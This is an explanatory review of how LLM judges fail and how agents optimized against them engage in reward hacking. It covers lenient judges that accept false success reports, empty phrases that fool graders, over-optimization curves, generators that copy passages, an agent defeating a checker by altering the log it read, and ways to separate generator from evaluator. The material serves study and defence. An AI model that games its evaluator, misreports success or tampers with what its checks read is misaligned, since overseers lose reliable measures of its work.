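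Lukassen and colleagues measured the effect of tone mainly on typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict and write no explanation. Most are language models with extra training for this purpose. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The LLM judges from 2026 were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge. The decision model had been unsure about most of the verdicts that changed, so its probabilities can help identify verdicts that need a second check. Well-calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often they are right, were still biased.

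### Leniency

Judges often accept failed work, especially when the agent reports success. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs of agents that operated computers and phones. Three people had labeled each run after reviewing every screenshot, and two senior reviewers had settled disagreements. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, and they relied more on the agent's account than on what the screen showed. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%.

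*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a similar pattern in feedback on 366 faulty high-school programs. The judges recognized more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Given 50 valid and 50 invalid items, such a judge would accept about 48 of the valid ones and at least 37 of the invalid ones, so it would rate about 85% of the feedback as valid when the true share is 50%.

Correlation with human scores can fail to reveal that a judge scores too high, because a judge that adds one point to every score still correlates perfectly with an accurate one. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

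One remedy is a minority veto, which rejects an item when even a few judges object. *Beyond Consensus* found that this worked better than a majority vote, though it couldn't make up for errors that most judges missed. In the same paper, correcting the scores with a small set of human labels worked better still. Sun and colleagues instead trained two judges on about 100,000 example judgments, with one training stage aimed at false reports of success. These judges came closest to the accuracy of the best commercial ones and cost 30 to 60 times less.

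### Meaningless phrases

Even a judge with a reference answer can accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a model in training began to produce only short openings such as "Solution", and its judge kept rewarding them. They then tested ten such responses on several judges. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a harder set.

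A judge that agrees closely with people can still accept meaningless answers. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on ordinary answers, yet it accepted the meaningless ones 66.8% of the time on average. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%. Human agreement studies use the kinds of answers that models normally give, so they can easily miss a flaw like this, but an agent searching for higher scores may find it.

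Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the larger model's rate to 50.9%, but increased the smaller one's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference, cut the larger model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of more general questions, removing the question reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

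Training the judge was the best remedy. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on them and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted the meaningless responses 0.1% of the time on average, and its kappa with human graders was 0.90. Training can therefore fix a known weakness, but the study did not test every phrase that an agent might find to fool the judge.

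### What rubrics change

A rubric breaks an overall verdict into smaller ones that a person can inspect. If a PaperBench submission scores 40%, a reader can see which requirements it failed and check the judge's decision on any of them.

Specific criteria can also help a judge find more errors. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, compared one general judge with a set of specialized judges, each of which examined one aspect of an agent's work, such as its plan or its use of tools. The specialized judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in the agents' logs, while the general judge found at most 154. These counts don't measure overall accuracy because they leave out false alarms, which a set of judges has more chances to raise.

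Jia and colleagues also used an automated search to rewrite the judges' prompts. This raised the plan-quality judge's agreement between repeated gradings from 0.628 to 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement. The better prompts often contained more detailed scoring rules. The search favored prompts that produced consistent scores, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judge evaluates plans better.

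LLM judges can score differently even when they use the same rubric. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, on criteria written for particular conversations, but stricter on general ones, so no fixed adjustment could make their scores comparable.

Good rubrics also take a long time to write. Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper and needed several weeks per rubric. They also tried a cheaper evaluation in which the judge only read the code and nobody ran it. One agent's scores under the two methods had a correlation of just 0.48.

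A rubric replaces the quality we want with a list of criteria, and an agent can meet the criteria without achieving the quality. For example, one rubric from Ryan and colleagues rewards product descriptions for using positive language and not mentioning weaknesses, so an agent can satisfy it by omitting even the flaws a buyer would most want to know about.

A list can also omit things that people care about. Zhu and colleagues measured how much human feedback their automatically generated criteria covered, counting a comment only if the judge reached the same view. The best sets covered 88% of the comments on two web-browsing benchmarks but only 60% on a benchmark of social interaction. An agent optimized on these criteria would get no credit for improving on the points they missed. PaperBench hides its rubric, which reduces the risk that the agent will tailor its work to the rubric, because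 it has to work out from the paper what to reproduce.

### Tests and judges compared

| | Executable tests | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only qualities that someone can turn into a runnable check | Almost any work a model can read, but less reliable on matters of taste and on long agent runs |
| Cost | Usually little compute per run, but good checks take time to write | At least one model call per verdict, and about $66 per PaperBench submission; detailed rubrics add weeks of expert work |
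| Repeatability | Same result each time if the code, data and environment stay fixed | Often high for one model and prompt, but scores can shift when either changes |
| Ease of gaming | Persuasive wording has no effect, but an agent can store expected outputs or alter the record that the test reads | Tone, padding, false reports of success and even empty phrases can raise the score |

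## What happens when an agent is optimized against a fixed judge?

When an agent keeps the answers its judge scores highly, a mistake that was rare at the start can become common. This can happen even with a fixed judge, whose model and prompt stay the same throughout. Some systems also update the judge as the agent trains, which changes the problem.

### Expected quality and expected score

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets out the problem in a few definitions. Let π stand for the agent's policy, which is the probability that it gives each possible output y to a task x. Each output has a true quality R(x, y) and a score from the judge R̂(x, y). Averaging these over many tasks and outputs gives two numbers:

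J(π) = E[R(x, y)]

Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)]

J is the expected true quality, and Ĵ is the expected proxy score, which the loop can measure because the judge supplies it. Nobody can observe J directly, so researchers estimate it from evidence the loop doesn't use, such as expert review or separate tests.

The signature of over-optimization is that Ĵ rises from one step to the next while J falls:

Ĵ(π_t+1) > Ĵ(π_t) and J(π_t+1) < J(π_t)

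Reward hacking can also occur without this signature. If an agent learns a trick that raises Ĵ but leaves J unchanged, users are no worse off, but the reported improvement is false.

If a judge makes the same error on every output, its ranking of the outputs is still correct. Suppose it always adds 2 points, so that answers worth 6 and 5 receive 8 and 7. The better answer still wins, and the judge's score Ĵ stays exactly 2 points above the true score J however long the search runs. The error would matter only if the loop compared scores with a fixed pass mark. A pass mark of 7, for example, would admit work worth 5.

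A judge's errors cause harm when they differ between outputs, because they can then change the ranking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimization pressure that builds up on the judge's bias. But even a large bias has no effect if it applies only to outputs the agent never produces.

### Picking the best of n samples

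The simplest way to optimize against a judge is to sample n outputs and submit the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of an agent's outputs are worthless but receive the judge's top score. A worthless output is then submitted whenever at least one of these appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

To follow J and Ĵ as well, suppose that the judge scores all the other outputs correctly and that their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The best of n such outputs has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so

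J = 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

Ĵ = J + (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Samples (n) | Chance that the winner fooled the judge | Expected score Ĵ | Expected quality J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.996 | 0.362 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

More samples help at first because the judge picks out better honest work. Quality peaks at n = 9 or 10 samples, then collapses while the judge's score keeps rising. The judge is right about 99% of ordinary outputs throughout, so it would do very well in a study of agreement with people.

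Researchers often measure how far optimization has moved an agent by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and old output distributions. This is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection, it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. An ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the winner of n has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore the winner's average value of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. Ties between outputs can make the true figure smaller, which is why the formula is an upper bound. Wahi credits the proof to Beirami and colleagues.

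The bound on the divergence grows slowly, from 1.40 for 10 samples to 3.62 for 100. However, even a small divergence can greatly change the gap between Ĵ and J. Wahi shows that if the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, and the divergence is d, the gap can change by at most M√(d/2). In the example, errors lie between 0 and 1, so the gap could grow by up to 0.84 with 10 samples. It actually grows by less than 0.09. With 100 samples, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 1, and errors in this range can't change the gap by more than 1 anyway.

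The gap also depends on the direction in which the policy moves. In Wahi's example, three outputs are equally likely at the start and equally worthless, but the judge overrates one of them. A policy that moves far from the starting point (a divergence of 0.280) but away from the overrated output has a smaller gap than one that moves slightly (0.013) toward it.

### Which mistakes a search finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested whether they could predict which of a judge's weaknesses an agent would exploit. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 kinds of meaningless response, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two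 rates by the 256 answers in each training step to get the "exposure" of each kind, which is the expected number of times it would be rewarded per step.

For example, a response that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but makes up only 1% of answers earns 2.3. The model exploited some response in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first response it exploited always had the highest exposure, but had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those 12 runs.

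A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge in the study graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, but models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from graded 93.3% correctly and was exploited in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the model rarely solved. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It also divides by the spread of the scores, so in a group of eight, an accepted answer gets a weight of

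√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each gets a weight of 0.54. If it accepts only one, that answer gets 2.47. On a hard problem, the one accepted answer may well be a meaningless one.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the responses in the model's earlier training data, because the model produced them by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore explains which mistake a model finds first, but provides little evidence about how often ordinary training leads to one.

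An agent can exploit a judge's mistakes without intending to deceive. A model can learn to output "{" without any concept of a judge, because the output appears by chance, the judge accepts it, and training makes it more likely. Best-of-n selection can pick out the judge's mistakes just by taking the highest of n scores. An agent that did understand its judge could deliberately produce outputs that the judge misgrades, making them more common from the start.

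### The reward-model experiments of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of over-optimization. It studies reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer by giving each answer a score. Having people judge true quality would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the rest to check them.

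They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. In both cases, it rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting quality set to zero, two curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: J(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: J(d) = d(α − β log d)

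α measures how quickly quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) under the first curve and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second curve, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

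Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger agent started better and gained less from optimization, but over-optimized by about the same amount.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimization with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the agent moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, agents trained with the penalty were no better than agents trained without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

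They also explain why random error can't account for the fall. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is also normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. When the two variances are equal, this is half a point. Noise therefore makes progress smaller than it looks but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favor length and continues to do so long after extra length has stopped helping.

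The gold model in these experiments was a reward model, so the experiments don't measure any difference between its preferences and what people want. The experiments also used models from the GPT-3 generation, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They thought the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

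The 2022 experiments left open how far to optimize for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answered this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks making the agent worse. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so if 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain would take a trillion. This gives developers of reward models a way to set a stopping point. It's less use for a prompted LLM judge, whose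 preferences don't come from a known number of comparisons.

Wahi describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of best-of-n and similar methods. They found that as optimization increases, true quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case where training did not inflate the judge's scores. The judge gave a probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these probabilities with an answer key on 25,600 of the model's own answers per run. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat during training. An ordinary judge built on the same model was about twice as far from the truth, but its scores were too low. So optimizing against a judge does not always lead to over-optimization, at least in runs of this length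 on problems with definite answers.

### Answer generators that learned to copy

*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied systems that look up passages relevant to a question and have a language model write an answer from them. Developers often grade these answers with a reference-free judge, which has no correct answer to compare them with. It instead checks qualities such as faithfulness, which is whether the passages support the answer.

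The training reward in this November 2026 study consisted of easily computed word-based measures that stood in for the judge's criteria, rather than the judge itself. For example, it gave credit for words that an answer shared with the passages. The results therefore show what optimizing a stand-in for a judge can do, and are only indirect evidence about training on a judge's own verdicts.

The generators learned to copy the passages word for word. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, those trained with the system's own trainer had an average accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Nagori counted only answers that a generator stated itself, so a copied passage with no answer received no credit. A reference-free judge would still rate the copied text as highly faithful, because a passage supports an exact copy of itself.

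Across twelve retrained generators, more copying went with lower accuracy (r = −0.74), and copying accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.55). The sample is small, but the correlation has a simple explanation, since accuracy fell where copied text replaced the answer. When a generator answered first and then copied, the answer was still there, followed by unnecessary text. Another trick, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy.

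A format penalty, a common precaution, made the copying worse. Nagori tested the penalty and a cleaning step, separately and together, in six matched sets of training runs. The copy rate reached 0.99 with the penalty and was 0.27 with cleaning alone. The judge's average score could also mislead, because it left out many of the answers that most needed checking. The RAGAS toolkit's widely used faithfulness measure returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from generators that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the base model.

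*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found similar behavior when the reward was a faithfulness score. A penalty for copying reduced the copying rate from 38.8% in the untrained model to 11.8%. But the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1%, and much more of its writing had no content. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and had less content.

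An agent can also get worse while its score stays flat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward gave partial credit for answers. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways to optimize against a judge (training, selection and prompt rewriting) and finds that none is always the most exposed to the judge's mistakes.

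Training can make a very unlikely behavior common, and the change is hard to detect by inspecting the weights. Selecting among samples can return only outputs that the agent already produces, so it will probably miss a rare exploit with a few samples but may find it with thousands.

A prompt, by contrast, can be read. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt made the agent repeat the judge's preferred vocabulary, and anyone who read the prompt could have seen this. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) measures this advantage by how often the exploit is stated in the prompt or the model's written reasoning. But a reader may not foresee what a prompt will do, since one added line can change the answers to every task. For the same reason, limiting the length of edits doesn't limit how much the agent's behavior changes.

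Wahi proves that if one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst possible gap between Ĵ and J is at least as large. The more flexible method is not necessarily more dangerous in practice, because a real search may never find that worst case, and a less flexible method may find a bad policy sooner.

Wahi illustrates this with a calculation that uses five possible outputs and two judges. One judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Wahi models training as a formula that can shift probability freely among the outputs, and a prompt as one that can shift it only in a fixed pattern and by a limited amount. The table gives the true quality J that results from Wahi's numbers.

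| Method | Judge that overrates rare outputs | Judge that overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Free shift (training), at the strongest setting | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited shift (prompt), at the largest budget | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Best of 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With the first judge, the prompt is protected because it can't concentrate on the rare outputs. With the second, the exploit is easy to reach, and the prompt ends up worse than training. Selecting from 4,096 samples does worst in both columns, but selecting from two does better than training in both. The order depends on where the judge's errors are and how hard each method searches. The calculation shows that no single ranking always holds, but it involves no language model, so it doesn't show which method is riskiest in practice.

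Many systems combine the methods, which can compound the effect of the judge's errors. If a new prompt raises the share of outputs that fool the judge from 1% to 5%, the chance that one of them wins a best-of-10 selection rises from 9.6% to 40%. If developers then train the model on the winning outputs, the exploit can persist in its weights even after they restore the old prompt.

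## What exactly has to be separated between generator and evaluator?

Developers often try to prevent reward hacking by keeping the evaluator separate from the generator. "Separate" can mean at least five things, and a system can have some of them without the others:

- Role: one agent does the work and another grades it, even if both run on the same model.
- Context: the evaluator doesn't see the conversation in which the generator produced the work.
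- Model: the evaluator runs on a different language model.
- Information: the evaluator has evidence that doesn't come from the generator, such as a database record or the behavior of a running program.
- Power: the generator can't change the evaluator, the records it reads or the rule that decides what the loop keeps.

A developer who pastes a model's code into a new chat with the same model and asks for a review has separated role and context, but not model or information. The checker that version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated was a separate program, but the agent still had control over the log the checker read.

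### Role

A 2026 report from Anthropic describes using a separate grader in an effort to get Claude to design web pages and build whole applications without human help. When agents evaluated their own work, they praised it confidently, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. This was especially common in design, where no test gives a clear pass or fail.

The engineer gave the grading to a second agent. This didn't remove the leniency, because the evaluator was also a language model and tended to be generous to model-written work. In early runs, it found real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work anyway. But making a separate evaluator stricter was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. The engineer did this over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, finding verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its prompt. This likely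 works partly because the engineer can demand harsh criticism in a prompt used only for grading without affecting how the generator works.

The engineer also asked a single agent and the full harness, each running Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable, although a wall in one level blocked the way. This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the harness also had a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features.

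When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer simplified the harness and had the evaluator check the work only at the end. The evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the newer model did reliably alone, but it was still useful on harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag audio clips and that the record button captured no sound. The usefulness of a separate evaluator therefore depends on how close the task is to the limit of what the generator can do.

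A separate grader also doesn't prevent the generator from working toward the grading criteria. Anthropic gave its generator and evaluator the same written design criteria. The criteria improved even the first drafts, but a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose from one version to the next, yet the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one.

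### Context

A separate evaluator may still read the conversation that produced the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters. They had a language model rewrite each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. The same model, with a different prompt, graded each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Human graders with backgrounds in the humanities rated the essays by the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions or the feedback.

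The author and the judge were each shown either one or three previous rounds. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings when both saw the same number of rounds. By the last rewrite, the human ratings were falling while the judge's scores stayed high. This gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though 23 essays per setting are too few to show that it disappeared.

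Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles exploited the same misreadings of the rubric because they ran on the same model. But they also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay in a fresh context, and those scores stayed close to the human ratings. If the model's weaknesses were enough to cause the inflation, this grader should have been misled too, so the shared history seems to have been necessary.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. Its scores were still too high, but the human ratings also rose in the later rounds. Both models are several generations old, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. *COBALT* (2026) gave newer models incorrect test cases as feedback on their code and still found considerable reward hacking within a single conversation. That confirms the general problem but doesn't test the effect of a history shared between author and judge.

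Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models, including GPT-5, to write patches and rate their correctness, then compared the ratings with test results. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99 when the model saw its patch in a user message in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

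This bias helped faulty patches most. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, so the code's position in the conversation mattered more. The bias was also weaker when a model rated work by another model or a person. A developer who tests an evaluator only on such work may therefore overestimate how well it will grade its own work.

Starting a new session doesn't always help a model find more errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for single reviews in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

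These results suggest that an agent that reviews its work repeatedly should start each review in a new session. They are less useful for judging small differences. Song excluded one set of reviews because a script seemed to contain text that should have come from the model, and the remaining records for these conditions don't include the model's raw output. The scoring program matched review comments with planted errors by line number and keyword, so it may have credited some comments wrongly.

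### Model

Using a different model as the evaluator is supposed to solve two problems. The first is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own or similar models' output above equally good work from elsewhere. The second is shared mistakes. If a model wrongly treats a function as sorting a list in place, it may write code that depends on this and then approve the code.

Self-preference is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of the same answer.

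Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify another complication. A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to grade answers to it, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer just by guessing. To control for this, they took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally wrong answer from another model. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

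Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B showed a real preference for its own wrong answers, picking them 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how often a model picks other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

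Roytburg and colleagues also reran a 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, which had found that models better at recognizing their own news summaries preferred them more strongly. With the control, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick an inferior summary when it was its own than when it came from another model.

Those experiments used older models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent ones on 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model answered every question, and then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

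D = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, D is 2. D averaged 1.22 positions overall, and the average was positive for all eight models, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made little difference. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions, so hiding the names is not a remedy.

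Counting how often a judge prefers its own answer would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above the others in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers very highly, and its D was only 0.97. The two Qwen models usually placed their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

Guessing can't explain a bias in every model, because random rankings would push the strongest model's answers down. But Ansari and colleagues don't yet have complete ratings from physicians, so it isn't clear whether a model ranked its own answers more accurately than the other judges did. A model may rank its own answers highly because it judges them by the same standards that presumably guided its writing.

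In a self-improving agent, self-preference matters less if one model writes all the candidates, since it raises their scores by similar amounts and leaves their order unchanged. It matters more if the loop uses a fixed pass mark or compares the candidates with work by people or other models. Mistakes shared by the generator and evaluator are harmful even when the candidates are only compared with each other, because they raise the scores of faulty candidates only.

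An evaluator can still make the same mistakes as the generator when it is a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

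Song then tested different models as reviewers, using the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors as in the study of fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, which was not significantly better than the 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and less capable model, scored 24% to 27%. Using a different model was therefore not enough to improve the review.

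Combining reviewers helped more. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. But on the 29 pieces where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a statistically significant difference. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude.

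The mixed pair also missed many of the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 ÷ 150), but both missed 65. Some errors were probably harder for any reviewer to find.

The best reviewer depended on the kind of work. A fresh session of Claude scored highest on code, but on tutorials every review by another model scored higher than Claude's. The other models also raised some false alarms, such as reporting that a feature or tool didn't exist, probably because they hadn't encountered it in training.

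Using different models may also not fully separate the generator from the judge. If a developer trains the generator on text written by the judge, the generator may learn the judge's preferences, a problem called preference leakage.

### Information

An evaluator can't judge something it has no evidence about, even if it is a different model with a fresh context. The evaluator for Anthropic's music program could click the buttons but couldn't hear the result, which limited its feedback on musical taste.

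Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small experiment on this kind of separation. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator stood in for the visitors and calculated sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator either accepted it or restored the previous version.

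Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first accepted any change the agent reported as an improvement. The second, a judge running on a stronger model, read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. The table gives averages over three runs for each evaluator. The site began with about 33 sign-ups.

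| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't increase sign-ups | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge that read the files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge accepted 9 of 18 changes, and 4 of those 9 reduced sign-ups. One of the 4 added a banner listing benefits, which made the page larger and reduced sign-ups by 23. The judge also rejected 3 of the 8 real improvements. A judge that accepted nine changes at random would do at least this well about 32% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that reading the files helped the judge choose.

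Park and Choi then gave the agent a task in which success depended on five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. On this task, the judge accepted no unhelpful changes, but the agent's own report was still wrong about half the time. So a separate judge was enough when the work contained the evidence.

They also tested whether seeing the sign-up numbers helped the agent. The final count averaged 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers and 110.0 when it learned only whether each change had passed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping good changes and discarding bad ones.

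The size of these effects depends on how Park and Choi built the simulator. The judge wasn't given the simulator's weight for each feature, and the best evaluator used the same count that measured success. A real website would have noisy visitor data and no perfect count. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a mistake after registering their plan. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and under it none of the three evaluators made a mistake on the first task. The new definition is more sensible, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one, but this is still an exploratory pilot.

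Outside information can also measure the wrong thing. In one cycle, the agent removed the email verification step for visitors, and simulated sign-ups rose by 7. The judge had rejected the change because it would only add unverified sign-ups. The experiment counted the rejection as a mistake, though the owner of a real website might well agree with the judge.

### Power

If an agent can change what its evaluator reads, it can raise its score without doing better work. To prevent this, Park and Choi ran the agent and the simulator in separate containers, on networks with no connection between them. The simulator could read the finished web pages but took nothing else from the agent. Before each run, they tried to fetch secret text from the simulator's exact address while inside the agent's container, and they started the run only if the attempt failed.

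This protects the simulator's code and stored results. The agent can still influence the score through the web pages, as intended.

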